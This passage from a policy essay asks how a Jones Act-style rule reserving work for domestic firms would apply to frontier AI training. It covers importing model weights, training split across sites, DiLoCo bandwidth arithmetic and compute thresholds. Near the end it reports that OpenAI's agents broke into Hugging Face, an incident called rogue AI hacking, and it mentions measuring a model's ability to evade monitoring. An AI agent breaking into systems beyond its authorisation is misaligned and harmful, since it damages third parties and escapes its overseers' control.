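| A data centre in Ohio answers a user in Texas | Cargo between two US ports | Yes |
| A data centre in Canada answers a user in Texas | Import | No |
| A developer trains a model in Texas and keeps it there | Making goods in a factory | No |
| A developer trains a model abroad and copies it to Virginia | Import | No |
| A developer copies the model from Virginia to Texas | Cargo between two US ports | Yes |

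A literal copy of the Act would therefore cover file transfers between American buildings but not frontier training. Governments have little reason to reserve those transfers for particular companies.

Congress could instead reserve training itself, but imports would undermine that rule even more than they undermine the Jones Act. Importers who bring fuel from Europe to New York still have to pay for an ocean voyage. A model with a trillion parameters (its learned numbers), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Sending it over a 10-gigabit line, the kind a medium-sized business can rent, takes about 13 minutes. A developer who found domestic clusters too expensive could train abroad and bring the model home for almost nothing.

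To prevent this, Congress would have to restrict imported models as well. It could set safety requirements for selling a model, wherever the developer trained it, as the EU AI Act does, and would then need no nationality test. Or it could ban models trained on foreign-built or foreign-owned clusters. That would go well beyond the Jones Act, which lets foreign ships bring goods into the country.

Even answers for domestic users could be generated abroad if the law did not restrict imports. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 6,000 kilometres away adds about 60 milliseconds to the round trip. Few people would notice that delay. In the figures DeepSeek published for its Huawei system, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer.

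Models that cross a border and then change raise the same question as Texas gasoline blended in the Bahamas. When developers download a foreign company's open-weight model and train it further at home, a regulator would have to decide whether the result counts as domestic. California's AI safety law, SB 53, handles a similar problem in measuring a model's size by adding up all its training. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (scoring the model's attempts at tasks and adjusting it towards the better ones) or other material change. This total doesn't settle a model's nationality, since half of the operations may have taken place in each of two countries.

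### One run in Wisconsin and Georgia

The link between Microsoft's Fairwater sites is the closest parallel to a voyage between two American points. The first site is in Wisconsin, and the second opened in Atlanta in October 2025. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts them roughly 700 miles and five states apart. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a dedicated network connects them directly, and sites under construction elsewhere in the country will eventually join it.

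TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre for this network in a year, and that the design can reach hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs across sites. The network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's own model developers and its Copilot products. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes separate network layers within a rack, within a site and between sites. Microsoft moves work among the sites depending on how much data each phase has to exchange and how quickly.

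These accounts come from the company that sells the system, and some of the engineering is still private. ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters* cites The Register's observation that Microsoft hadn't specified the technology that connects the distant sites. Training across sites is older than this system. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models describes training the largest one on accelerators in several data centres, which exchanged results over Google's own network.

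A three-part rule would have no trouble classifying Fairwater's location, since both sites are in the United States and Microsoft runs both. The difficulty comes with a site abroad. Data Center Frontier describes the design as repeatable around the world, so suppose that a third site in Norway did a third of the work on a model. Congress could choose among at least three rules:

- The whole run counts as domestic if any part of it takes place on American soil.
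- The run counts as domestic only if all of it does.
- Each country's rule covers only the share of the computation done there.

The Jones Act covers "any part of the transportation" between American points, which suggests the first rule. Under that rule, Washington would require the Norwegian site to be American-built and American-owned. If Norway had passed the same law, it would require the two American sites to be Norwegian-built and Norwegian-owned, and nobody could legally carry out the run. The second rule would let a single foreign site exempt the whole run. The third avoids both results but would leave the American government with no say over a third of the training.

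Reporting duties don't conflict in this way. If the United States and Norway both required notice of the same run, the developer could send both governments the same document.

### How often the sites have to talk

How far a run can spread depends on how much data its parts exchange. In ordinary training, each accelerator uses a different batch of text to calculate a gradient, which is a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would reduce its errors. The accelerators must then average their gradients and update the model before any of them can start the next step.

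Take the trillion-parameter model again, and suppose that two sites exchange one terabyte of changes over a link that carries one terabit a second. A byte is eight bits, so:

Transfer time = 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^12 bits per second = 8 seconds

If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange data after every step, the machines spend 8 seconds waiting for every 10 they work:

8 ÷ 10 = 80 percent extra time

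If they exchange data only once in 100 steps, the delay becomes small:

8 ÷ (100 × 10) = 0.8 percent extra time

A developer can also shorten the wait by adding bandwidth. At 100 terabits a second the same transfer takes 0.08 seconds, which is tolerable even after every step. Large companies with their own fibre can afford this. Exchanging data less often requires much less bandwidth, but it changes the mathematics of training.

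The best-known method for doing so is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site starts from the same model and trains it alone for H steps. It then works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, a coordinator averages those movements over the N sites:

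Δ = (1/N) × Σ (θᵢ after H steps − θ at the start)

Here θᵢ is all the parameters at site i. The coordinator feeds the average into a second optimiser, which sets how far the shared model moves, and sends the new version back to every site. A model-sized update crosses the network only once every H steps, so traffic between sites falls by roughly a factor of H.

The drawback is that the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them is cruder than averaging gradients at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the method's central limitation, though it also cites work in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training for the same amount of computation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version in which the sites don't all have to exchange updates at the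 same moment. The coordinator applies each update as it arrives, which suits long-distance networks with uneven delays.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) examined how good the fibre between sites has to be by simulating four sites and a hub joined by 1,000 kilometres of standard fibre, about the distance between Microsoft's two sites. Telecoms companies normally engineer such links to deliver perfect data 99.999 percent of the time. In the main test, training needed only 5 bits for each number in the update, compared with 16 in a common format, and a site could miss 2 percent of the exchanges with little harm.

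Reddy's results also show that the one-terabit link in the example is modest. A single wavelength of light carried 52 billion 16-bit numbers a second over the simulated distance, or about 0.83 terabits, and 158 billion numbers at 5 bits each. For a trillion parameters:

16-bit format: 10^12 ÷ (52 × 10^9) ≈ 19 seconds

5-bit format: 10^12 ÷ (158 × 10^9) ≈ 6 seconds

One fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths.

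The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale. Reddy's main test trained a network of 22,000 parameters, and the language model in a further test had 70 million and was far from fully trained when the test ended. With 4-bit updates, small errors also built up, and the loss in quality grew from 1.8 percent after 40 exchanges to 86 percent after 640. Reddy fixed this by having the hub apply exactly the rounded update that the sites received. A simulation of this size doesn't show that a frontier model would train well over a low-bandwidth link, and Reddy says that the precision a language model needs late in training has not yet been measured.

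Frontier developers have had little reason to try very low-bandwidth links. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run over sites thousands of kilometres apart and found it feasible, but expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Spreading a run requires extra fibre and engineering, which a company will accept when no single site can supply enough power.

If a training run is spread over several countries, each government could close the site on its own soil, but the other sites might be able to continue with less computing power. In Reddy's small test, a model whose sites each missed about a quarter of the exchanges ended up 7 to 16 percent worse, depending on how long the interruptions lasted. Governments that wanted to halt such a run would probably need to act together, whatever the nationality of each site's owner.

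### What stays in place

A data centre is harder to move than a ship. In 2026 a Chinese tanker could join the American coastal trade within weeks of the waiver, and in earlier decades the owners of three American-built gas carriers moved them to foreign registers. A data centre's owner can't transfer it this way, because it depends on a power supply, permits and buildings that took years to arrange. In Wisconsin, Microsoft paid in advance for upgrades to the local grid, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*. At Abilene, the last building opened more than a year after the first. Accelerators are portable, but a company that removed them would still need another site with hundreds of megawatts of power.

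A government can more easily inspect clusters already on its soil because the owner has spent billions of dollars on a site it can't move. The owner will accept a good deal of reporting before it gives up the income.

The workload moves much more easily. A customer with a copy of its code and data can start work on rented machines in another country as soon as the provider has room, and the rush by Chinese developers to reserve capacity abroad before the November rule shows how quickly they can respond. Some parts of training are easier to move than others. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts for the developer to score, and separate groups of machines can do this with little contact. This is much the same work as answering users, so a law that reserved only training would also need to specify whether this work counts as training.

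The next investment can also go elsewhere. The UAE, for example, reportedly plans to disperse the later phases of its AI campus. Accelerators make up about half the cost of a site like Abilene, and their owner replaces them with a better generation within a few years, so it soon has to decide again where to spend a similar sum.

A rule that made domestic clusters much more expensive might look successful at first. Existing sites would keep running, especially if Congress exempted them, as it would probably have to. The loss would appear a few years later, when developers built fewer new clusters in the United States. If the build test covered chips and opened a price gap like the one in shipping, a developer could train in Canada instead. The coastal fleet shrank over decades, but domestic compute could decline faster because the equipment ages faster and a trained model is free to ship.

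Requiring companies to report large training runs and admit inspectors would also raise the cost of building at home, but the increase would be tiny next to a total of tens of billions of dollars. Companies that choose a site for its power supply are unlikely to leave over paperwork, though they might leave over slow approvals, because idle accelerators are so expensive.

### Why a size threshold may miss the target

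The Jones Act needs no threshold because it covers any cargo, from 250 kegs of nails to a tanker of jet fuel. A rule for frontier training has to separate the most capable models from the rest, and governments have mostly done this by counting the operations used in training. Biden's revoked order and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to review its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. A count of operations meets both criteria well, because developers plan their hardware and schedule before training starts, and the compute provider's billing records give an independent estimate.

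Information Anthropic published in December 2026 makes the 10^26-operation threshold look badly placed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so it is probably fair to compare Anthropic's figure with the threshold.

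By the standards of late 2026, 10^26 operations is a small job. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of peak, the assumption in the earlier examples:

10^26 ÷ (1.02 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 245,000 seconds, or just under three days

Huawei's site at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 36 days to train a model of this size. A company could therefore do the whole run at one site, which is well within the reach of several countries.

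That seems at odds with Microsoft's case for its linked sites. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quoted Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, as saying that training now took "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Both statements may be accurate. Developers use far more computing on experiments and on serving customers than on the final run of any one model, and the largest models may be much bigger than the typical one. Microsoft also sells the infrastructure, so it had an interest in describing the need as large.

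Because Anthropic's statement uses the word "most," its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have passed 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov points out in the LessWrong discussion. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about three times that amount. If even one model passed 10^26, Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because the definition covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The law would then cover the company, but many of its models would not count as frontier models. Nesov also guesses that newer methods have cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third. If both guesses are right, a developer starting now could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold.

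Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models for a while, until algorithms improved further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Radar Digital notes that in Anthropic's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from later training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to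 developing new systems. It would also give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal work.

California seems to be moving away from relying on size alone after a discouraging experience with SB 53. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In November the state recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists these as proposals, so the legislature may narrow them. As written, they would apply to small developers as well as large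 ones and would give officials information about training while it is under way, which the federal measures of mid-2026 do not.

Setting a threshold too low does little harm if developers who cross it only have to fill in a form, but it would do much more under a three-part rule. A threshold of 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, would cover fairly small developers, who would have to wait for American-made chips. A threshold of 10^26 would leave out most of the year's Claude models, so the government would accept the drawbacks of the build test for a rule that missed much of the frontier.
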